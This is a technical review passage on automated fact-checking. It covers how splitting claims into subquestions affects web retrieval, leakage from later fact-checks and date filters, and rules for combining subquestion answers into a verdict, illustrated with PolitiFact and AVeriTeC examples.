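| Method | Human-written questions | Generated questions | Claim alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocNLI | 59.6 | 44.7 | 36.9 |
| MNLI | 48.8 | 41.0 | 35.2 |
| NQ-NLI | 34.5 | 38.8 | 40.9 |
| BM25 | 47.5 | 36.2 | 39.2 |

Random choice scored 24.9. The students scored 69.0, based on comparing each student's choices with those of the other two.

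With DocNLI, the human-written questions raised F1 by almost 23 points over the claim alone, and the generated ones raised it by about 8. But splitting the claim made retrieval worse with NQ-NLI, whichever questions it used, and BM25 also did worse with the generated questions. (The paper's text gives DocNLI as the exception to the benefit of splitting, but its table shows that the exception is NQ-NLI.)

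The test favours the human-written questions, because a paragraph that bore on the claim counted as relevant only if it answered one of them. The annotators had also written the questions from a paragraph of the same article. So the result shows that a suitable entailment model can match questions to answers when the text is certain to contain the answers, which is often not the case on the open web.

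### Searching the web for a claim about plastic bags

For their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues built a system that has to find its own documents. The claims it checks include James Quintero's claim about illness after San Francisco's ban on plastic grocery bags, which he made in a panel discussion on 10 October 2016. The system works in six steps.

1. A language model writes ten yes/no questions. One is whether emergency-room visits for salmonella and similar illnesses rose after the ban.
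2. The system sends each question to the Bing search engine and collects ten pages, leaving out pages from after the date of the claim and pages from fact-checking sites. For the question about emergency visits, one result is a HuffPost article of February 2013. It reports a study that blamed the ban for a 46% rise in deaths from foodborne illness.
3. The system extracts the text of each page. This fails for about a third of the pages because of paywalls, PDF files and blocks on automated reading. An average claim still has 45 readable pages of about 1,560 words each, or some 70,000 words.
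4. The system cuts the text into overlapping passages of 30 words, uses BM25 to find the ten that best match the questions, and adds 150 words of context on either side. It keeps the four pages with the best passages.
5. A language model summarises what each of the four pages says about the claim, with an instruction not to judge it. When Chen and colleagues asked for one summary of all the pages together, the model often added an unreliable verdict.
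6. A smaller model, DeBERTa, reads the claim and the summaries and picks one of PolitiFact's six labels. Chen and colleagues trained it on the 800 training claims of ClaimDecomp.

The results for the claim about gun deaths in the United States show how such a search can answer an implied question. According to one summary, the country has the 32nd highest rate of gun violence deaths, so it does not lead the world by rate. The system predicted "half true", one step from PolitiFact's rating of "mostly false". But the summaries were easy to misread. An annotator used them to answer "no" to whether the country has the highest number of gun deaths, although all four give rates or percentages and none gives national totals.

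### What the questions added to the search

To see how much the questions contributed, Chen and colleagues varied the search and measured accuracy on 200 test claims.

| Evidence for the classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None, only the claim | 25.5 |
| Search with the claim | 24.5 |
| Search with human-written questions | 27.5 |
| Search with ten generated questions | 33.0 |
| Search with ten generated questions, no date or site limits | 49.0 |
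| PolitiFact's justification paragraph | 57.5 |

Searching with the generated questions led to the right label for 66 of the 200 claims. Searching with the claim itself did so for only 49, slightly fewer than with no evidence.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the claim, because more queries also bring in more pages. At ten pages per query, searching the claim alone brings in about 10 pages and a human-written list about 30, while the generated questions brought in 67 on average. Accuracy rises in the same order. The classifier receives at most four summaries, but a larger pool gives the system a better chance of finding four good pages. Chen and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the generated questions did better than the human-written ones. A fair test would let a search on the claim return as many pages as the questions do, but they did not run one.

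The questions seem to help mainly with the web search, rather than with choosing passages. When the system searched with the ten questions but selected passages with the claim, accuracy was 31.5%, compared with 33.0% when it used the questions for both. Selecting passages with PolitiFact's justification paragraph, which no checker of a new claim would have, also gave 33.0%. Precise selection probably matters less because each passage comes with 150 words of context on either side. The summaries may have helped more, since accuracy was 29.0% when the classifier read the passages directly.

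Differences of a few points in accuracy are hard to interpret because search engines change. When the same queries were run again two months later, only 30% of the pages found by either search were found by both, and accuracy fell to 29.5%. That drop is not statistically significant, but it is two fifths as large as the gap between searching with questions and searching with the claim.

### Leaks from later fact-checks

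The search for Quintero's claim also turned up an Austin American-Statesman article headlined "Did bag ban cause disease? Evidence is shaky". The article was published on 25 November 2016, more than six weeks after the claim, and cites PolitiFact's rating of "mostly false". A system that reads this page can copy the verdict without checking the claim. The date limit removes the page, but blocking fact-checking sites might not, because the page is on a newspaper's site.

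Such leaks explain why accuracy is so much higher without limits. Chen and colleagues excluded PolitiFact's own pages throughout, but other organisations often check the same claims. With either the date limit or the site limit alone, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 33.5%, almost as low as with both. The date limit still allows earlier fact-checks, and the site limit still allows later news reports, so accuracy would have fallen less under one of them if either kind of page had contributed much. Nearly all of the extra 16 points therefore probably came from fact-checks published after the claim, which both limits remove.

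Unrestricted search appears to add 23.5 points to the claim-only classifier's accuracy, but restricted search adds only 7.5. Other datasets have the same problem. In MultiFC, whose evidence came from unrestricted search, Chen and colleagues found at least one page from a fact-checking site for 83% of the claims.

### How many questions the evidence could answer

Chen and colleagues tested whether the evidence would help a person, which accuracy on six labels doesn't measure. They showed crowdworkers the summaries for 50 claims and asked which of 161 reference questions the workers could answer from the summaries.

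They compared two prompts for the summaries. With four worked examples in the prompt, 82.5% of the summaries were faithful to the page, compared with 66.0% with instructions alone. Using the more faithful summaries, the crowdworkers could fully answer 42.9% of the questions and partly answer another 21.1%. The less faithful summaries appeared to answer slightly more, 47.8%, probably because the model had added details that were not on the page. Judging summaries by the number of questions answered, without checking the sources, would therefore favor the less faithful ones.

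The crowdworkers could fully answer every question for only six of the 50 claims, and 36 claims had at least one unanswerable question. The crowdworkers often disagreed (Fleiss' kappa was 0.32), so these counts are approximate.

Chen and colleagues found several causes for the missing answers. In some cases the information appeared on the web only in a fact-check, for example because the fact-checker had to phone or email someone to get it. In other cases the system had not generated a relevant question, or had generated one that made no sense without the claim.

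### Asking in rounds

A search often raises new questions. For example, the HuffPost article on the bag ban relies on a single study, so the obvious next question is whether other researchers accept its method. A system that generates all its questions before searching cannot include this one, because it has not yet found the study.

The organisers of the 2024 AVeriTeC competition supplied a store of roughly 1,000 web pages for each claim. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes three of the leading entries. InFact, the winner, writes up to ten subquestions, answers them from the store and bases its verdict on the answers. Papelo asks questions in rounds, so earlier answers can lead to new questions. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, its developers report gains over writing all the questions at once. HerO has a model invent passages from an imaginary fact-check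 of the claim, then looks for real text that resembles them. An invented passage can contain the terms that a useful source would use even if it gets the facts wrong.

InFact reached 72.4% accuracy with GPT-4o, and HerO reached 75.2% with Llama 3.1 70B. A version of Papelo that could use all four labels reached only 41.5%, but it used the much smaller GPT-4o mini and searched the web instead of the store. These scores therefore don't show whether rounds help.

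Putta and colleagues built a system that searches the live web, writes an analysis of what it finds and searches again if it detects a gap. Using a model with only four billion parameters, it was right on 76.4% of the 500 AVeriTeC development claims. Always answering "refuted" would be right on 61.0%. They do not report results without the repeat searches, so we can't tell how much those searches contributed.

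### Claude Opus 4.8 with four kinds of evidence

In August 2026, *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* directly compared one search with several rounds of searching, using Claude Opus 4.8 to give the verdicts. The model received either no evidence, the results of one keyword search, the results of several rounds of searching, or the evidence that human annotators had collected. The claims came from AVeriTeC and from ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts.

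| Evidence | AVeriTeC, 63 claims (%) | ClimateCheck, 55 claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 69.1 |
| One search | 38.1 | 60.0 |
| Search in rounds | 47.6 | 56.4 |
| Annotators' evidence | 87.3 | 70.9 |

In the version with rounds, the model could either choose a label after the first search or request a second search. Compared with a single search, this produced six more correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and two fewer on ClimateCheck. The gain on AVeriTeC might not come from better queries, because the second search returned up to eight passages and the single search returned three.

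The most surprising figure is the 81.0% with no evidence. The AVeriTeC claims date from 2021 or earlier and fact-checkers have written about all of them, so the model may have remembered the outcomes. An experiment in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) suggests that memory plays a part. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, judged 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, first as written and then with the names replaced by placeholders. The share of true claims it accepted fell from 42% to 13%. Garbled sentences could explain some of this drop, since the masking turned a claim about a Russian vaccine against COVID-19 into one about a vaccine against a person. But a control model that could not have memorised the outcomes changed in the opposite direction, which supports the memory explanation.

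*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* concludes that retrieval is the bottleneck, based on a 49-point gap between results with evidence from one search and results with the annotators' evidence. Only the evidence differed, so its quality clearly mattered. But a model given three irrelevant passages may reasonably answer "not enough evidence", and the benchmark counts that as an error if the annotators had found better evidence. Sensible abstentions may therefore account for part of the gap. The figures also show that poor evidence can make a model abandon a correct answer it already had.

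### Training one model for the whole process

ProFact, which Yang and colleagues released in June 2026, trains a single small model to write questions, search and give the verdict. The model first writes up to five questions. It then answers them one at a time, searching a fixed store of pages as often as it needs within an overall limit of 12 steps. Because it writes all the questions before it starts searching, it can adapt its searches to what it finds but not its questions.

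Training rewards the model for questions and answers that match the annotators' wording and for correct verdicts. Yang and colleagues ran ProFact, InFact and HerO on the AVeriTeC development claims, using the same four small models for each.

| Model | InFact accuracy (%) | HerO accuracy (%) | ProFact accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.8 | 61.0 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.7 | 67.8 | 70.2 |
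| Qwen3-4B | 56.9 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.1 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

ProFact's lead over HerO is large only for the smallest model. InFact does much worse here than with GPT-4o, so its long series of prompts seems to require a stronger model. Training also made the process faster. With Qwen3-8B, ProFact took 22 seconds per claim and InFact took 288.

Without the rewards for questions and answers, ProFact's accuracy fell by about 4 to 7 points. The official AVeriTeC score, which also requires the evidence to resemble the annotators', fell by 7 to 17 points, but it uses the same measure of word overlap as those rewards. The drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence that feedback on each stage helps a small model, although it doesn't show whether the questions improved.

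### Separating search errors from judgement errors

A developer who knows only that a verdict is wrong doesn't know what to fix. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (November 2026) describes a test on 293 claims from FEVER, its successor FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC. The researchers used a model with nine billion parameters and recorded which passages reached the step that gives the verdict. They tried several search procedures, and the table shows the results for four of them on the 100 AVeriTeC claims, using the full collection of web pages.

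| Procedure | How it searches | Accuracy (%) | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Once, with the claim | 36 | 1.1 |
| Gate | Again if the model thinks a fact is missing, up to three rounds | 34 | 2.7 |
| Question ledger | With up to three questions, then a follow-up for each unanswered one | 37 | 4.6 |
| Tool agent | However the model chooses, with up to six searches | 42 | 10.9 |

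The question ledger is the closest of these to checking by subquestions. It changed the evidence behind about four in five verdicts across all 293 claims, but the changes did little good. On AVeriTeC, it corrected seven verdicts and made six correct ones wrong.

The tool agent's 6-point lead over the single pass is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −3 to +15. When the researchers repeated the single pass on all 293 claims, 32 verdicts changed, even though the input was the same for all but one of them. In a later run that reduced this instability, the gate gained 1 to 4 points on the three datasets, and the tool agent still had no clear advantage. On 714 further claims about Wikipedia content, the agent was 1.5 points less accurate than the single pass.

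A fifth procedure puts each answer into the next question. To check whether a company's founder was born in France, the first question is who founded the company, and the second is where that person was born. The researchers tried this only with small collections of the annotators' own evidence, where it was 14 to 23 points less accurate than the single pass. Many of the failures were replies in the wrong format, so a stronger model might do much better.

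The researchers used the same small collections to see what goes wrong when evidence is easy to find. The table sorts the errors the single pass made on claims for which the annotators had cited evidence.

| What happened | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
| The system found it but dropped part of it | 2 | 3 |
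| The software failed | 4 | 2 |
| All the evidence arrived, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With small collections, nearly all the errors arose after the search, while with full collections, most occurred when some of the evidence was missing. The two columns are not quite comparable, because for the full AVeriTeC collections, evidence counted as retrieved if the search returned any passage from each cited page, even an irrelevant one. A missing page also doesn't prove that retrieval caused the error, since another page might have been enough.

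Some errors came from rules meant to prevent unsupported verdicts. For the claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country, the model found the right sentence and treated it as refuting the claim in its reasoning, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough information". Another rule, meant for claims that report someone's words, was triggered by "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. On AVeriTeC with the small collections, such rules lowered the accuracy of the single pass from 71% to 65%.

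Extra rounds of searching could still help on the open web or with a stronger model. But they cannot recover a page that is not in the collection or correct a verdict that contradicts the model's own reasoning, so it seems worth checking where the evidence went missing before adding more searches.

### Checking dates

Checkers should compare a claim with what people could have known when the speaker made it. For Biden's claim about murders, that means the figures available in August 2020, not the full-year total that came out later. The later figure is still useful, as long as the checker records it separately.

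A search engine's date filter is not enough to enforce this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on almost 400 forecasting questions, using only results that supposedly predated each question. On Google, at least one page contained major later information for 71% of the questions, and at least one gave away the answer for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. They collected about 100 pages per question, so at least one leak per question was quite likely. A language model did the scoring.

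The leaks came about in several ways. A missile database that first appeared in 2017 had entries up to 2023. A 2016 article had a sidebar of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also leak an outcome, since a timeline that runs to 2025 without mentioning a war suggests that there wasn't one. Fact-checks concern past events more often than forecasts do, so the rates may differ, but a later update or sidebar can mislead a fact-checker in the same way.

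*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) used this kind of filter to build the QuanTemp++ collection and also removed results from more than 150 fact-checking domains. Lu and Setiawan dated the evidence and found that only 4.1% of it came from after the claim, and that a date limit made no real difference to accuracy. But they relied mainly on dates in web addresses and search results, which would not reveal a later update.

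On AVeriTeC, their model judged 84.4% of the true-or-false claims correctly when it could use all the evidence, and 78.2% when it could use only pages dated no later than the claim. They attribute about half of the difference to hindsight. The rest comes from losing other evidence, because about 60% of the answers had no reliable publication date and the date limit removed most of those too.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend using saved copies of pages from before the cutoff to test a system fairly. Someone checking a single claim can do something similar by opening an archived copy, reading the main text without the sidebar and noting the date of each figure.

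### Keeping verdicts out of the evidence

Anyone testing a system should block fact-checking sites and also check the text of the pages for leaked verdicts. Rating labels and phrases such as "we rate this" are warning signs. Putta and colleagues report that GPT-4o with OpenAI's search tool reached 74.6% on AVeriTeC, but that it often retrieved the fact-checks that the dataset's labels came from. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a new claim.

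Outside a test, an earlier fact-check is a good place to start. The checker should follow its links to the original sources and count the fact-check as one source, even if many newspapers repeat its verdict.

### Turning questions into search queries

Some good questions make poor queries even when they include every name and date. For the claim about gun deaths, the list from Chen and colleagues includes "Does the claim account for population size?" Anyone can answer this by reading the claim, and no page published before the claim could mention the claim. The useful query is for gun deaths per 100,000 people by country. To find out whether Biden compared equal periods, a checker needs the dates each set of figures covers. It helps to keep two versions of such a question, one that explains its relevance to the reader and one that names the facts to look up.

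Other questions stay ambiguous even after the checker has read the claim in context. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* lets the model answer "Cannot be decontextualized" in such cases instead of guessing. A checker can likewise mark the question "unknown" and say what is unclear.

### When to stop searching

A model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should stop searching. In the AVeriTeC test with Claude Opus 4.8, the model requested a second search on only 16 of the 63 claims, but 33 of its final verdicts were wrong, so it gave at least 17 wrong verdicts after a single search. An agent can also fail to stop when it should. On the small Wikipedia collections in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, about half of the tool agent's investigations ended only because the agent repeated an earlier action.

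It is safer to decide when to stop for each question separately. The checker can stop on a question once a source answers it directly and a search for contrary evidence finds nothing that would change the answer. If two differently worded searches find nothing relevant, the answer should be "unknown", perhaps with a note on whom to contact. A new question justifies another round only if its answer could change the verdict or the explanation. For the bag ban, whether the study is sound is such a question.

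## Turning the answers into a verdict

The simplest way to combine the answers is to count them. In their 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues score a claim by the share of its *N* subquestions that have the answer "yes",

*v* = (number of "yes" answers) / *N*,

and divide the range from 0 to 1 into six equal intervals, one for each PolitiFact label.

| Share of "yes" answers | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 to just under 1/6 | Pants on fire |
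| 1/6 to just under 2/6 | False |
| 2/6 to just under 3/6 | Mostly false |
| 3/6 to just under 4/6 | Half true |
| 4/6 to just under 5/6 | Mostly true |
| 5/6 to 1 | True |

Biden's claim about crime gets two "yes" answers, for the figures, and two "no" answers, for the comparison between them. Its score of 2/4, or 0.5, is just high enough for "half true". PolitiFact gave the same rating, but the match depends on which questions are on the list. Removing one of the implied questions would raise the score to 2/3 and change the label to "mostly true". Adding a question about whether presidents have much influence on crime, with the answer "no", would give a score of 2/5 and the label "mostly false".

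A short list of subquestions can't produce every label. Three questions allow scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which never give "half true" or "false". Four questions never give "mostly false". It takes at least five to produce all six labels, but the lists in ClaimDecomp average fewer than three. The rule therefore gets some claims wrong whatever the answers are.

### The test on 50 claims

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on 50 claims, using answers written by annotators who could see the justification paragraph. The test therefore measures only the last step, without errors from searching.

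| Method | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Mean error in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.05 |
| The same, after a person removed irrelevant questions | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Random labels | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.68 |
| Most frequent label every time | 0.06 | 0.23 | 1.31 |

The rule clearly beats random labels and is off by about one label on average. Its accuracy is only six points higher than that of always giving the most frequent label, a difference of about three claims out of 50. Removing irrelevant questions helped a great deal, although the researcher removed an average of only 0.3 per claim. The lists are so short that one question can easily move the verdict by a label or two.

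Counting also seems to lose much of what the justification paragraph contains. In their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the paragraph itself. On the 200 validation claims, from which the 50 were drawn, its accuracy was 52.5% and its mean error 0.64. But this comparison favors the classifier, which had 800 training claims to learn PolitiFact's habits from. PolitiFact also paraphrases the definition of the label in many of its rulings. In the Biden ruling, it writes that he "leaves out important details", which is part of its definition of "half true". Chen and colleagues removed only the sentence that names the label, so the classifier may have picked up on such phrases.

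### Where counting goes wrong

Chen and colleagues identify three causes of error, one of which is that some questions matter more than others. One claim said that the stock market crashed when Obama was elected and rose when Trump was elected. Its subquestions have two "yes" and two "no" answers, which makes it "half true", but PolitiFact rated it "mostly false". The claim is interesting mainly because it implies that investors were reacting to the winner. The question "Did Obama cause the stock market crash when he was elected?" tests that implication, but it gets the same weight as a question about a percentage.

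Irrelevant questions distort the score whatever their answer is. For DuVal's claim that the United States is the only major oil producer to ban exports of its crude, the model annotation has two questions, whether the country is the only one ("yes") and whether the ban is complete ("no"). Suppose someone adds "Is the ban bad for the economy?", which economists dispute and which has no bearing on what DuVal said. A "yes" would raise the score from 1/2 to 2/3 and make the verdict "mostly true", while a "no" would lower the score to 1/3 and make the verdict "mostly false".

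The remaining problem is polarity, which is whether a "yes" supports the claim or counts against it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a claim that a person implied something, paired with the question of whether the person did *not* imply it. They found few such cases, but a question can have reversed polarity without containing a "not". One reference question about Marsha Blackburn's vote is whether she voted for an alternative version of the bill, and a "yes" weakens Taylor Swift's criticism. Another, about the congressman who supposedly let payday lenders exploit soldiers, is whether service members have any protections, and a "yes" again favours the politician over the advertisement.

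### Coding polarity and weights

Both polarity and importance are easy to add to the formula. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the answer to question *i* favours the claim and 0 if it goes against it, and let *w*ᵢ be the question's weight. The score becomes

*v* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*_N*s*_N) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*_N).

If all the weights are 1 and every "yes" favours the claim, this is the simple share again.

Suppose someone rewrites the implied questions about Biden's claim as "Do the two figures cover different lengths of time?" and "Does violent crime include offences other than murder?" The facts are the same, but all four answers are now "yes", so the simple rule gives a score of 1 and the label "true". If the checker records polarity by marking both questions as counting against the claim, their *s* values are 0 and the score returns to 2/4.

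A checker can rewrite each question as a statement and its negation, then mark which of the two must be true for the claim to hold. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3 write such pairs for their retrieval experiment. It turned "Will changes in this law raise taxes for anyone?" into "The changes in this law will raise taxes for someone" and "The changes in this law will raise taxes for no one". Seeing both statements makes a checker less likely to mistake which answer supports the claim.

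Weights can correct the verdict on the stock market claim. Suppose the answer to whether Obama caused the crash is one of the two "no" answers, and the checker counts that question twice. The score is then 2/5, or 0.4, which is "mostly false", as PolitiFact ruled. Any weight above 1 and up to 3 gives the same label, so the checker doesn't need a precise weight.

No fixed preference for literal or implied questions works for every claim, though. The stock market claim needs extra weight on an implied question, while DuVal's needs it on the literal one. Counting DuVal's literal question twice gives 2/3, or "mostly true", which was PolitiFact's rating. But both adjustments rely on knowing the right label before choosing the weights. A fair checker would have to set the weights before seeing the answers, perhaps by asking how much each answer would change a listener's mind. Chen and colleagues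 suggest training a model to estimate importance but did not build one.

### Requiring every part to hold

Many systems that split claims into stated parts use a stricter rule and count a claim as supported only if every part is supported. *VeriTrail* requires this for its "Fully Supported" label, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* applies it to the sentences in its tests. The rule treats the parts as joined by a logical "and", so a claim with one false part is not supported, however many of its other parts are true.

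The drawback is that errors add up. Suppose every part of a claim is true, and the checker gets each answer right with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The claim passes only if all the answers are right, and the probability of this is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 for four questions and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 for ten.

If each answer is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a checker that needs every answer to be right would reject about two thirds of true claims with ten questions. To pass 90% of true claims, it would need to get about 97.4% of its answers right with four questions and about 99% with ten. In practice, errors are not independent, since one misread source can spoil several answers. If errors tend to occur together, more true claims pass than independence would predict, but the rate can't exceed 90% as long as each answer is right only 90% of the time.

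The strict rule rarely passes a false claim. If exactly one of ten parts is false, the claim passes only when the checker gets that part wrong and the other nine right, which has a probability of about 0.04. The rule therefore looks good on collections where most claims are false, even if it rejects many true ones.

A softer version uses the geometric mean of the subclaims' probabilities, as in the training reward of *Distill and Align Decomposition*. A claim whose two subclaims have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 fails a strict rule that requires at least 0.5 for each, but passes if the threshold applies only to the geometric mean, which is 0.6.

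### Majority votes and thresholds

A majority vote is much less sensitive to wrong answers, but it can also accept a claim that is partly false. The table shows the results for five questions, again assuming independent answers that are each right 90% of the time.

| Rule | True claims accepted | Claims with one false part rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Every part must hold | 59% | 93% |
| One "no" is allowed | 92% | 31% |
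| A majority must hold | 99% | 5% |

Majority voting is a poor way to combine answers about different parts of a claim, because each part is a separate fact and one can be false even if the other four are correct. Voting makes sense when several people answer the same question, since each vote is then evidence about the same fact.

Real-world false claims often have only one false part, so a majority vote over the parts would accept many of them. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 subclaims, about three per rumour. Roughly 81 of the rumours (about 20%) and 97 of the subclaims (about 8%) are false, so a false rumour has at most about 1.2 false parts on average.

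The choice of rule can change which method appears better. In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared checking medical answers from language models fact by fact with checking them in "snippets" that keep related clauses together. They repeated part of the comparison in 14 settings with five aggregation rules. Snippets did better in 12 settings when two false parts were enough to make an answer false, and in seven when one was enough. When an answer counted as false only if every part was false, checking fact by fact did slightly better on one of the datasets. Iqbal and colleagues conclude that evaluations of splitting methods should state the rule.

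Their own system uses a compromise for statements with several parts. They prompt the model to call a statement true only if every *material* part is true. A wrong drug class or direction of effect is material, but acceptable rounding and rare exceptions are not. This amounts to the strict rule with zero weight for unimportant parts, so the verdict depends on fewer answers being right.

### The ordered rule and CREDENCE

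The strict rule has only two outcomes, so it needs an extension for parts that the evidence doesn't settle. An ordered rule goes through the possibilities in a fixed sequence:

1. If the evidence refutes any part, the claim is refuted.
2. Otherwise, if any part is unknown, the claim is unsettled.
3. Otherwise, the claim is supported.

The order matters because one refuted part is enough to refute the whole claim, even if other parts are unknown, as with the claim about the two monkeys.

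*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes this rule in a system that splits compound sentences into simple statements. It gives the example of two scientific claims that differ by one verb, with a gene variant delaying the loss of certain nerve cells in one and causing it in the other. Each claim also contains two other statements, both true. Both claims came out as supported when judged whole, because the evidence for the true statements hid the error. After splitting, the system found the one false statement and refuted the claim that contained it. A majority vote would have wrongly supported that claim, because two of its three parts were supported.

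Tran and colleagues measured accuracy on five collections, with the same model judging whole and split claims.

| Collection | Claim judged whole (%) | Claim split into parts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| PubHealth | 68.8 | 69.9 |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1 | 67.0 |
| SciFact | 54.1 | 79.9 |
| CovidFact | 69.1 | 71.2 |

These results are weaker evidence for the ordered rule than they seem. The paper is inconsistent about which rule produced them. Its description of the experiment gives the majority label as the verdict, but a later passage specifies the ordered rule and rules out a majority vote. The largest gain, on SciFact, also starts from a very low baseline. Checking claims whole scored 54.1%, while always answering "refuted" would score 66%, because 124 of the 188 claims are false. Tran and colleagues also kept only true and false claims, so the test can't show whether the system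 is right to leave a claim unsettled.

Some claims use "or", "not" or "if" rather than just "and". *TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a fact-checking system in which a language model writes out the parts of a claim and a logical formula that connects them. "A or B" is true if at least one part is true. "Not A" swaps true and false, and "if A, then B" is treated as "not A, or B". An unknown part can leave the whole formula unknown, and if the software can't parse the formula, it falls back on a majority vote.

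Such a formula handles polarity well, but it doesn't capture causation. For example, the claim that San Francisco's ban on plastic bags led to more emergency-room visits could be written as "if the city banned bags, then visits rose". That formula is true whenever both events happened, even if they were unrelated. It is also true if the city never banned bags. Checking the claim therefore requires a separate question about whether the ban caused the rise.

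### Classifiers and language models

A trained model could in principle learn how much each answer matters. But every claim has different questions, so the model can't learn a fixed weight for each question from past claims. It has to learn from general features, such as whether a question is literal or implied, or from the text. The classifier in Chen and colleagues' open-web system uses text, taking summaries of the evidence as input. Such a model can adapt to a six-label scale, which fixed rules do badly, but it needs examples with verdicts and learns the habits of whoever gave them. Chen and colleagues also tried ChatGPT as the classifier and found it less accurate than the smaller model they had trained. That was in 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

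A language model can also reach the verdict by reading the questions and answers together. It can often tell from the wording that a "yes" counts against the claim, or that one question matters more than the rest, so nobody has to code polarity or weights. Akhter and colleagues have a 14-billion-parameter model decide from the claim, its subclaims, the evidence and sometimes a label for each subclaim. Roy Dipta and colleagues give the judge in their training program stricter instructions, which come close to the ordered rule.

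This flexibility makes the verdict harder to predict. The model may ignore an answer, give too much weight to a vivid one, or repeat the published verdict on a well-known claim from its training data. Akhter and colleagues leave a comparison with fixed and trained rules to future work, so it is unclear how much a language model improves accuracy at this step. For now, it seems best to use the model to propose polarity and weights, which a person can check, and to calculate the verdict from those.

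### Rules for implied questions

Most of these rules were designed for the stated parts of a claim. The next table applies them to Biden's claim, first using the answers to the two literal questions and then the answers to all four.

| Rule | Literal questions only | All four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers | True | Half true |
| Every part must hold | Supported | Not supported |
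| Majority | Supported | Tie |
| Ordered rule | Supported | Refuted |

With only the literal questions, every rule approves a misleading claim. With the implied questions added, the ordered rule returns "refuted", which is too harsh because it suggests that Biden's figures were wrong. Averaging gives the right label here, but it would give the same score to a claim with two correct figures and two invented ones.

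Existing tests often hide the problem. Tran and colleagues count "half true" as "supported" when they reduce the six labels of LIAR-PLUS to two. Their prompt for splitting claims also forbids new information, which excludes implied questions. The system would therefore label Biden's claim "supported" and be scored as correct, but a reader would learn nothing about the faulty comparison.

A better approach is to keep the two kinds of question apart. The checker first applies the ordered rule to the literal questions to decide whether the claim is accurate, and if it is, turns to the implied questions. An answer that goes against the claim on an important point makes the verdict "accurate but misleading", which corresponds roughly to the cherry-picking part of AVeriTeC's fourth label. Iqbal and colleagues similarly give each snippet of medical advice one label for whether it is correct in general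 and another for whether it is correct for the patient. The labels differ for 124 of the 2,524 snippets, for example where sound general advice would be wrong for the person who asked, and averaging the two labels would hide these differences.

Separate results for the literal and implied questions still don't show how misleading a claim is. DuVal's and Biden's claims both pass the literal questions and fail implied ones, yet PolitiFact rated DuVal's "mostly true" and Biden's "half true". The exports to Canada were a small exception to the ban, whereas the faulty comparison undermined Biden's main point. Choosing between neighbouring labels requires judging how much the missing facts would change a listener's impression, which no formula based only on yes/no answers can do.

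### What to do with "unknown"

In Chen and colleagues' formula, an "unknown" counts the same as a "no", because only "yes" answers add to the score. For example, three answers in the model annotation for the post about Nancy Pelosi's Tesla shares would add nothing. The answer to whether the purchases were improper insider trading is "no", and the answers to whether Biden's order covered all federal vehicles and whether Pelosi bought the shares the day before it are "unknown".

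| Treatment of "unknown" | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as "no" | 0/3 | Pants on fire |
| Leave the question out | 0/1 | Pants on fire |
| Count it as half a "yes" | 1/3 | Mostly false |
| Try both answers | 0 to 2/3 | Pants on fire to mostly true |

PolitiFact found "an element of truth" in the post, a phrase it uses for "mostly false". Giving unanswered questions half credit produces the same label here, but only by luck, since it assumes that each unknown fact is as likely to favour the claim as not. Leaving those questions out is worse, because a claim's score can rise when the checker fails to find an answer. If the checker couldn't establish whether Biden's two measures were comparable, dropping that question would raise his score from 2/4 to 2/3 and change the verdict from "half true" to "mostly true".

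Trying both answers is the most honest of the four options. If every combination of answers gives the same label, the checker can announce a verdict. If not, the checker should leave the claim unsettled and name the question that would decide it. Separately, Akhter and colleagues found that wrong labels for the parts harm the final verdict more when a model is confident than when it abstains, which also favours abstaining.

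Under the ordered rule, however, a claim with even one "unknown" answer can't be "supported", no matter how strong the evidence for its other parts. Only 7% of the answers in the 50-claim test were "unknown", but unanswered questions are much more common with evidence from the web. The rule would deny a "supported" verdict to all 36 claims that left crowdworkers with an unanswerable question. Marking the essential questions before searching would keep an unanswered minor question from blocking the verdict.

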